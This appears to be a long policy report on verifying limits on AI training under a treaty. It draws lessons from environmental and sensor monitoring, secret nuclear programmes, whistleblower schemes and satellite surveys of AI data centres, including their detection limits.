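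A new method would also have limits. *Air quality panel holding talks with Punjab govt. and ISRO*, on the exam-coaching site Civilsdaily, reports the CAQM chairman's view that burnt area doesn't measure how much smoke the fires produce. Farmers may also adapt again once officials start fining them for burn scars, for instance by ploughing sooner. In November, iFOREST launched Fire Watch, its own platform for finding missed fires, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothi. Fire Watch will probably stay accurate for longer if officials don't fine anyone because of it.

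### Monitors with something to sell

In China the second sensor exposed a problem with the companies that ran the first one, rather than people avoiding it as in India. Chinese city leaders are judged partly on air quality, and some officials manipulated the readings by spraying water near the sensors or, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and spread each firm's work over several provinces so that the firms wouldn't grow close to local officials.

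Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, compared the stations' readings with satellite estimates of pollution. The satellite estimates dropped in 2016 and then stayed flat, while the stations' pollution readings kept falling. This divergence alone proves little, because satellite estimates are less precise than ground readings. So the economists looked at what had changed between the cities and the firms.

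Cities had begun to give their monitoring firm other public contracts. Before the reform, the chance that a city had such a contract with the firm later assigned to it was 12.5%, and afterwards it rose by 16.6 percentage points. The increase came only from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but the satellite estimates didn't change.

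Better maintenance by skilled firms, which might also win more contracts, wouldn't explain why the leader's age mattered or why enforcement changed. Officials took fewer actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with companies 30 to 45 kilometres away, but enforcement over noise and water pollution showed no such change. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130% of what the reform had achieved in cities with these contracts.

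The central government could have barred the six firms from doing other business with the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that it didn't because fewer firms would then have bid for the monitoring work. An AI verifier would face the same choice. Only a few companies have the skills to inspect a large AI data centre, and the developers they would inspect are also their best potential customers. Barring inspectors from other contracts with those developers would make inspection more expensive, but the Chinese experience suggests the ban would be worth the extra money.

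### Ships that don't appear on the map

At sea, the independent sensor, radar, finds far more vessels than the public record contains, but this is much weaker evidence of evasion. Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was designed to prevent collisions. Campaigners and researchers also use the signals to follow fishing fleets. If a vessel switches off its transmitter, it disappears from their maps, but radar can still detect it.

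Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, matched AIS signals to vessels in satellite radar images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, compared with 21 to 30% of transport and energy vessels. Much of the untracked fishing was around Africa and in South and Southeast Asia.

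The three-quarters of fishing vessels missing from the public map are not necessarily hiding. The international rule on AIS covers large ships on international voyages but mostly leaves fishing boats to national law, and many countries don't require them to carry it. Some governments track their fleets through a separate, unpublished system, so a vessel's own authorities may know where it is even when the public map doesn't show it. Satellites also miss some of the weaker AIS signals in crowded waters.

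The study also has no earlier baseline, whereas researchers in Brazil and India could compare the same places or farmers before and after authorities began using the official sensor for enforcement. A single comparison of radar with AIS can't distinguish vessels that stopped transmitting from those that were never required to transmit.

Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for vessels that had been transmitting and then fell silent. They estimated that fishing vessels hid up to 6% of their activity from 2017 to 2019 by deliberately switching off AIS. The estimate covers only vessels that use AIS, so it isn't directly comparable with the 72 to 76%, but it suggests that deliberate silence explains a small part of what is missing. Silent periods were common near the edges of national waters, which looks suspicious, but some crews were hiding from pirates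 or from competitors who might follow them to good fishing grounds.

Later work shows that radar can also provide evidence that people are following the rules. Seguin and colleagues (2025) found industrial fishing vessels in 47% of the coastal protected areas they studied, and about two-thirds of those vessels were untracked. But many protected areas allow some industrial fishing. Raynor and colleagues (2025) looked only at areas that ban it. Using radar and AIS together, they found about one-ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometre as in unprotected waters. AIS alone could not have ruled out the possibility that crews had switched off their transmitters at the boundary.

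For AI, the nearest equivalent to AIS is a register of chips or data centres. If the register is voluntary or has many exemptions, an unregistered data centre may be legal, and inspectors will waste visits finding that out. A treaty should therefore require every owner above a certain size to register, including the military. Then an unregistered site would be a violation whatever its chips were doing.

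### A second measure for AI

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. For forests, Richards and colleagues similarly predict that PRODES will become less accurate as the enforcement tied to it gets stricter. The Indian fire count is the clearest case, since it lost most of its accuracy within about four years of becoming the official standard. A verifier that punishes AI developers based on one measure, such as a building's heat or the computing that a data centre reports, should expect that measure to become less accurate too. It needs a second measure to detect when the first has stopped working.

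With two independent measures, the verifier can also estimate how many sites both miss. Suppose one team searches satellite images and finds 60 undeclared data centres, another uses electricity records and finds 50, and 30 sites are on both lists. The image search found 30 of the 50 sites on the other list, or 60%. If it found the same share of all undeclared sites, there are about 100, of which 80 are on at least one list and 20 are on neither.

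This works only if sites missed by one search are no more likely than others to be missed by the other. A small data centre is harder to see and uses less electricity, so both searches would tend to miss it, and the true number would probably be higher than 100. The second search should therefore rely on a quite different kind of evidence from the first. For example, hiding the cooling equipment doesn't make employees less likely to report a site.

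It's less obvious what to do when the second measure finds a violation. Richards and colleagues recommend keeping monitoring separate from enforcement, so that landowners have no reason to distort the scientific record. That is reasonable for a forest survey, but no government would ignore a secret training run to protect its statistics. As a compromise, the verifier could use the second measure only to choose where to send inspectors, and base any penalty on what they find. Evaders would still have some reason to avoid the second measure, but less than if its findings alone could lead to a penalty. The verifier could also keep part of the second measure secret, or change it every few years.

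The verifier should also sample activity below its threshold. PRODES data can't show whether landowners have moved to clearings of under 6.25 hectares, because PRODES doesn't map clearings that small. A treaty that monitored only training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have the same blind spot, and developers could split a large project into several runs just below that threshold. The draft treaty's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP would help at declared sites. If the number of runs just below 10²⁴ FLOP rose sharply after the ban began, inspectors would know to check those runs first.

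## Case histories of states hiding nuclear work

There are many farmers and ship crews, most have little money, and they have to guess what a satellite can detect. A state hiding an AI project would be a much more capable opponent. It could photograph its own sites from orbit to see what a rival would notice, and its intelligence service could spy on the inspectors. The closest precedents are secret nuclear programmes. There are too few for statistics, and much of the information is still classified, so a handful of case histories is the best evidence available.

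### India's tests in 1998

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was free to test a bomb, but the United States wanted to stop it. In late 1995, US intelligence agencies detected preparations at the Pokhran test site. American diplomats protested, and many observers believe this persuaded India to call off the test. Best (1998) points out in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, that the protests may also have taught India what American intelligence could detect.

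A new Indian government took office in March 1998 after promising in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. Its leaders told American officials that they planned nothing hasty, while a small circle of ministers and officials planned the tests and took care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect. The United States learned of the tests on 11 May, when India announced them. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, acknowledged that "we did not get it right."

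Tenet gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out why. Jeremiah found that the agencies collected far more satellite images than their analysts could examine. He told reporters that the CIA had effectively no spies in India, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA*. Analysts had also assumed that India would not do something so damaging to its foreign relations. The EurAsian Times reports that a satellite photographed the preparations six hours before the blasts, but the India analysts weren't on alert and saw the pictures only when they arrived at work. That detail is hard to check, but it fits Jeremiah's findings.

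Better satellites alone would probably not have helped. India had also surprised the United States with its first test in 1974, and the official explanations for the two failures are "strikingly similar", according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*.

The 1995 protest shows a dilemma an AI verifier would also face. Confronting a state with evidence may stop one violation, but it helps the state hide the next one.

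### Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha. They checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. But after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that bombs need. Iraq left this programme out of its declaration, and some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors didn't visit.

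Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used huge electromagnets. The United States had used the same method during the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so foreign analysts weren't looking for it. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20, according to the US Air Force's survey of the campaign.

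Inspectors found Iraq's uranium enrichment equipment only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept inspections almost anywhere. Its first declaration to the UN still left out the enrichment programme. Then an Iraqi engineer defected and described it, and American intelligence helped the inspectors follow the equipment as Iraq moved it. In late June 1991, inspectors photographed a convoy carrying parts of the magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July, about nine years after it began.

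The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples there.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Satellite images played a larger part in Syria, but they couldn't establish what a building was for. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials thought by 2003 that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with Syria, but they didn't know where. In 2005 new information pointed to a region in eastern Syria. Analysts searched images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates that looked complete from the outside.

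Syria's hidden reactor didn't have the visible cooling system or large power supply that a reactor normally has, and Syria had disguised the building's outline with extra walls and a false roof. Analysts went back through older pictures, but the only good ones showed much the same finished building.

In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. They showed a reactor vessel similar to one in North Korea. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images. The officials wouldn't say who took the photographs or how they got them. By spring 2007, construction had been going on for about six years. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, when the reactor was perhaps weeks from being able to start.

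The officials were certain that the building was a reactor, but they had low confidence that Syria wanted it for weapons, because they hadn't found the other parts of a weapons programme.

The IAEA learned about the reactor only in 2008, and complained in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that nobody had told it in time. Inspectors got one visit, in June 2008, after Israel had bombed the site and Syria had demolished and buried the ruins. They still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israel's missiles, an explanation the inspectors thought unlikely. Syria also said the site's pumps supplied a water treatment plant five kilometres away, but the pumps were not connected to it until after the bombing. The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

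Syria didn't let the inspectors back into the site until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2026 they saw the newly excavated cooling system and confirmed that it was consistent with a reactor, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). They also inspected about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, at a site that the new government had reported in July. Journalists at the 2008 briefing had asked where the reactor's fuel would come from, and the officials had no answer they could share.

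The IAEA's board has since closed the investigation, after almost two decades, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*.

### Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow

An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. It is unclear how the group knew, and American intelligence may have known already. Researchers in Washington then used commercial satellite images to identify the site as an enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. Construction had begun only about two years earlier, but Iran later admitted it had worked on enrichment for 18 years. It argued that its agreement with the IAEA didn't require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, which left a legal gap in monitoring throughout construction.

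Fordow is a small enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, Iran. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that they already knew about it. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. Iran said work on the plant began in 2007, but satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

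Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### How long detection took

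| Hidden work | Approximate start | Officially disclosed | Lag | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's test preparations | spring 1998 | 11 May 1998 | under two months, but too late | India's announcement |
| Iraq's enrichment programme | 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years | a defector, and inspectors after a war |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | April 2008 | 7 years (6 for US intelligence) | photographs from inside |
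| Syria's fuel store | 2007 or earlier | July 2026 | about 19 years | a new government |
| Iran's Natanz plant | 2000–2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 years | an exile group |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2002–2007 | September 2009 | 2–7 years | Western intelligence, then Iran |

With lags this long, a verifier would rarely catch a short training run before it ended. If the chance of discovery is constant, as assumed earlier, a verifier with a mean lag of six years would catch a 4.5-month run in time only 6% of the time, and a two-year run only 28% of the time.

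Lags may be shorter with AI. Most of the nuclear lags include years of construction, and a secret data centre would take time to build too. Satellite images are also far more plentiful now that commercial companies photograph most of the world's land every day. Analysts looking for a building like the one in Syria would probably have pictures of it half finished.

More overhead images wouldn't necessarily reveal a building's purpose. In Syria and at Natanz, analysts learned where to look from other information, then used satellite images to check it. In Syria, photographs of the building's interior convinced them. An AI verifier would probably also need to combine satellite images with other information, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look identical from above to one serving an old model.

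### Secrets that never came out

The table includes only secrets that came out, and this selection bias makes detection look easier than it is. Suppose ten states each hide a site, and outsiders find five of the sites after an average of six years but never find the rest. A historian would report an average lag of six years, because the five undiscovered sites would be missing from the record.

Syria's fuel store, for example, would not have appeared in a version of the table drawn up in June 2026. Inspectors had suspected undeclared nuclear material since they found the uranium particles in 2008, but they couldn't locate it, and might never have found it if Assad had stayed in power. Similarly, foreign governments had long suspected South Africa of having nuclear weapons, but it was South Africa's president who disclosed in 1993 that the country had built six bombs and then dismantled them.

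The public record also omits some successes, because an intelligence agency that quietly stops a programme has little reason to publicise it. Agencies protect their methods too, so the record may credit exiles and defectors with discoveries that came from intercepted phone calls. The five or six disclosures suggest that satellites alone rarely settled whether a state was hiding nuclear work, but they are too few and too selectively reported to show that human sources work better than satellites. Nobody knows how many sites every method missed.

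### Whistleblowers and interviews in AI verification

Baker and colleagues have drawn a similar conclusion about AI verification. Three of the six layers they propose rely on people and need little preparation: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues think any layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented, but they say it is unclear how effective the three human layers would be.

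The main objection is that a state can keep a secret project small. As a rough illustration, suppose each insider has a 1% chance of talking each year, independently of the others. A project with 500 insiders then has a 99% chance of leaking within a year. With 50 insiders the chance is 39%, and with 10 it is 10%. Only people who know the project's purpose should count as insiders, which is why India confined its planning to a small circle. A large data centre needs hundreds of builders and technicians, but most of them could believe they were working on an ordinary one.

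Loyalty matters as much as the number of insiders. If each insider's chance of talking falls to 0.1% a year, the project with 500 insiders is no more likely to leak than the one with 50 was at the earlier rate. A state can lower that chance by choosing people who believe in the project and by threatening their families.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the newest work on this, lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. For whistleblowers, it suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid its informants more than $2 billion since 2010, but those informants didn't have to flee a secret police force. Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offence, even when a superior orders them. This would make it harder for a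 government to tell its engineers that reporting such a project was treason.

Interviews can get information from people who would never volunteer it. Inspectors can question several employees separately and compare their accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment. That may reassure governments, but a researcher with something to report is unlikely to reveal it in front of an official from home.

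Human sources can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" described mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the United States used his story to argue for war. A tip should therefore lead to an inspection before any penalty.

### Research is harder to detect than training

Human sources would matter most for limits on research, because there is so little else to detect. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On the assumptions used earlier, eight H100s do that much computation in under four days.

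Scher considers a cluster small enough to fall below both the draft treaty's hardware limit and its lower training threshold effectively undetectable. Secret nuclear programmes needed reactors or enrichment plants, whereas a small team of AI researchers needs only a few servers and a place to work.

Research is still partly visible, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. They also tend to keep records of their experiments, which inspectors with a warrant could find. And few people have the necessary skills. Scher puts the number worth monitoring at tens of thousands, small enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

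Making the research illegal would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems least likely to hold for a secret state project, since the state would order the work and could protect the researchers from prosecution.

One of Scher's more promising proposals is to have inspectors, or software that keeps the code confidential, check the code for training runs at declared sites. A state might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster and then want to use it on its large, monitored one. An unfamiliar method found there would be evidence of secret research elsewhere. This check wouldn't help against a state that also had a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

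AI could make human sources less useful. Companies are trying to automate AI research, and if they succeed, a secret project might need chips and a capable model but hardly any researchers. Few people would then be available to interview or able to report the project. Whistleblowing is ready for use today, but it may be less effective by the time a treaty exists.

### Access to military sites

A tip about a site is of limited use if inspectors can't go there. Syria claimed that Al Kibar was a military site and that it therefore didn't have to give the IAEA any more information. The IAEA replied that its agreement with Syria made no exception for military sites, and it offered to arrange visits in a way that protected other secrets. The IAEA was right about the agreement, but it couldn't force Syria to let inspectors in.

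The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. But Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, which would embarrass the accuser if the inspectors found nothing. A request could also expose the spy or informant behind it.

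An AI treaty could lower the risk of exposing whistleblowers by giving each side a fixed number of short-notice visits a year that it need not justify. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed up to 18 inspections a year, though only at declared bases. If both sides used their whole quota every year, a visit prompted by a whistleblower would look like any other. Random inspections of ordinary buildings would make such visits even harder to identify.

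Data centres may also be easier to open to inspectors than weapons laboratories. Inspectors looking for undeclared compute mainly need to know whether a building contains large numbers of AI chips, and they can often find that out without seeing what the chips are working on. A military could cover its screens and still let inspectors count the racks, but persuading it to let them verify what the chips do would be much harder.

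A state with something to hide may still refuse access. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation, or presuming that the state is hiding one. The verifier would then not have to prove what the state was hiding, but other governments would still have to act. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still asking for access 17 months later, when they accused Iran of "stonewalling". In that time, a developer could have completed three 4.5-month training runs in a row.

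## Satellite surveys of AI data centres

Satellites can photograph a data centre's roof even if a government keeps inspectors out of the building. Independent researchers already survey AI data centres with commercial satellite images, which gives some evidence of what a verifier could find without anyone's permission. The surveys describe large sites fairly well once analysts know where to look, but they work much less well for small sites. So far, they have mostly covered owners who weren't hiding their construction.

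### How analysts recognise a data centre

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, a large box with a flat roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish it. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside, as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators stand in a line beside the building, and a nearby substation normally connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a similar building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

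Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have ten-metre pixels, small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts want pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count cooling fans, and those images can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

Researchers usually learn of a data centre from other sources before looking for it in satellite images. Epoch AI gets most of its leads from news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then uses images to confirm them. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for large clearings there and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find data centres by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, and found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images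 poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, which is consistent with the experience with secret nuclear sites.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Its researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans. They multiply that figure by the number of units in an image of the site.

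One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Some of the heat they remove comes from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that a whole Google site needs at most 1.2 times as much power as its computers, so the computers could draw between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

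According to Epoch AI, the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, because the same equipment removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, for example how fast the fans turn. Its researchers haven't seen errors that large in practice. When they had another figure to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. They had used the same figures to tune the model, however, so this test favours it. A further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity.

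Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI's researchers first identified the units at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

Converting power into computing is harder because satellites can't see the chips, so researchers have to infer their type from who owns the site and what chips that company was buying at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis and the largest in the world, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 0.84 kilowatts for each. At Huawei's site in Horinger, in northern China, the figure is about 2.1 kilowatts. A megawatt in Memphis therefore provides about two and a half times as much computing as one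 in Horinger, and guessing the wrong chips could distort an estimate more than the worst cooling error.

### How much the survey covers

Epoch AI began publishing its survey in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that they held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Most of the other 85% was in places that the researchers hadn't studied yet. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported the 15% figure correctly, but its headline could give the impression that the rest was hidden.

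The share has since tripled. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put it at 27% in July 2026, with more than 60 sites running or under construction. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites. The survey now includes 99 sites, and Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world's total computing capacity is also an estimate.

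The percentage rose from 27% to 44% in about two months, too fast for construction to explain much of the increase. It mainly measures how much of their search the researchers have completed, so it can't serve as a detection rate. They look for the largest sites first and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. A treaty verifier would need to account for far more than 46%, but it would start with the owners' declarations, which Epoch AI doesn't have.

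### Huawei's site at Horinger

Most of the sites in the survey are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. Huawei's Horinger data centre in China is a better test of what satellites can do in a less open country. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used commercial satellite images to study its three zones, which contain almost identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold AI chips, which need much more power per rack than ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing.

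The images also showed signs that some of these buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts". Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each colour. Cottier and Bye concluded that three buildings were in use and that the fourth would be by December.

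Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the computing in use at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Epoch's figure for Colossus 2, though still one of the largest totals in China. To get from power to chips, the paper uses estimates of Huawei's sales and assumes that chips enter use four months after they are sold. It also reduces its figure for the buildings' capacity by about a quarter because the racks in the area are reportedly only 76% full, which satellites could not have shown.

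The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, but this wouldn't matter for many rules. On the assumptions used earlier, a 100-day run on the whole site would use between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold either way. The uncertainty would matter for sites close to a limit, and inspectors could visit those first.

Images are even less useful for showing who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another data centre in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. It identifies ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. A treaty that held developers responsible for training runs would need contracts or inspections to identify who was using them.

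### How much warning construction gives

Epoch AI's records show how much warning a verifier could get from the construction of a new building. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first AI building was running by 11 June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites typically go from empty land to operation in under two years. For gigawatt sites, it estimates 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction.

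The verifier in the earlier example, with a mean detection lag of six months, caught only 53% of 4.5-month runs in time. If it could also have found the site during 20 months of construction, it would have caught 98%.

But satellite images can show a building site before they show that it is an AI data centre. Bulldozers cleared all three zones at Horinger at the same time, and only the cooling equipment later showed which buildings were suitable for AI. The first of these buildings looked complete in an image from 24 February 2025, three and a half months before the image that showed it running. If the verifier had only those three and a half months of useful warning, it would catch about 74% of runs. The warning could be shorter still if an owner converted an existing building, since Epoch AI allows only three months for installing servers in a finished one.

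### Checking what owners say

The Federation of American Scientists studied two sites where overhead images contradicted the official record. In October 2024, Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. The following April, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel was still only nearing completion in August.

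Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped. It first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase.

xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 revealed 35. A good satellite image would also have shown them. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

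In both places, analysts had an address and a specific claim to check. A verifier would have the same for a site declared under a treaty, and could use images to see whether the owner had added unreported buildings or cooling. The cases are much weaker evidence that satellites can find undeclared sites. Khazna also had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas an evader would say that a finished site wasn't ready or was a warehouse. Images are much better at exposing a false completion date than a false purpose. In May 2024, before Khazna's announcement, the Ajman site was two fenced construction yards and some storage units near a housing development.

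### Buildings that give nothing away

Cloud was the main obstacle for satellites over the Amazon. It matters less for data centres, because a building stays in place for years and the sky eventually clears. A closer equivalent to the Amazon's cloud is a building exterior that doesn't reveal what is inside.

Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on them, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but it shows that an owner can house a lot of AI hardware without the usual signs, even when it isn't trying to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Horinger suggests this is a little too pessimistic when the cooling is visible, although dense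 cooling shows only that a building can run powerful computers.

Look-alike buildings are worse for a verifier than cloud because they don't go away, as cloud does, and because the owner can choose them. Brazilian landowners couldn't decide when cloud would block an alert, but someone hiding a data centre would pick a building because it looked ordinary.

Thermal images may help tell a running data centre from an idle one. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that one of these images reveals activity at a large bitcoin mine through the heat of its cooling systems and transformers. But a bitcoin mine also runs specialised chips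 around the clock, so a hot building with a lot of cooling could be a bitcoin mine or an AI data centre.

### The 10-megawatt limit

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that it recognised every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

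Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, attribute the result to how cooling needs vary with a site's size. They assume about one kilowatt per chip, less than the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier for a whole site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it is found | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | very large arrays of towers or chillers | few other places | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
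| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large chillers | mostly on much bigger buildings | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 3.5 × 10²³ |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of them on such a small building looks unusual. The cooling equipment at a site a tenth as large does not stand out, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents can fit inside a 12-metre container.

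This account is plausible, but the test behind the 10-megawatt figure was small. A classifier that normally finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, or different for another program. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

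A search must also avoid flagging too many ordinary buildings. A classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce 5,000 false alarms in a country with five million commercial buildings, and someone would have to check them. That may be manageable in a search for data centres above 10 megawatts, because few ordinary buildings have so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The same researchers put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, not counting the hotels and supermarkets that look similar.

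Data centres kept below the 10-megawatt limit are likely to be missed, like forest clearings kept below the minimum size in Brazil's surveys. INPE could lower its minimum when it got sharper images, but sharper images would not distinguish a small data centre's ordinary air-conditioning units from those on other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the same problem with photographs from drones and aircraft.

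The limit is also measured in heat, whereas a treaty would limit computing. Ten megawatts can power about 4,800 H100-equivalents with the chips at Horinger, or almost 12,000 with those at Colossus 2. As chips become more efficient, evaders will be able to do more computing without exceeding the limit. But the leading companies' sites are becoming easier to see, because the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

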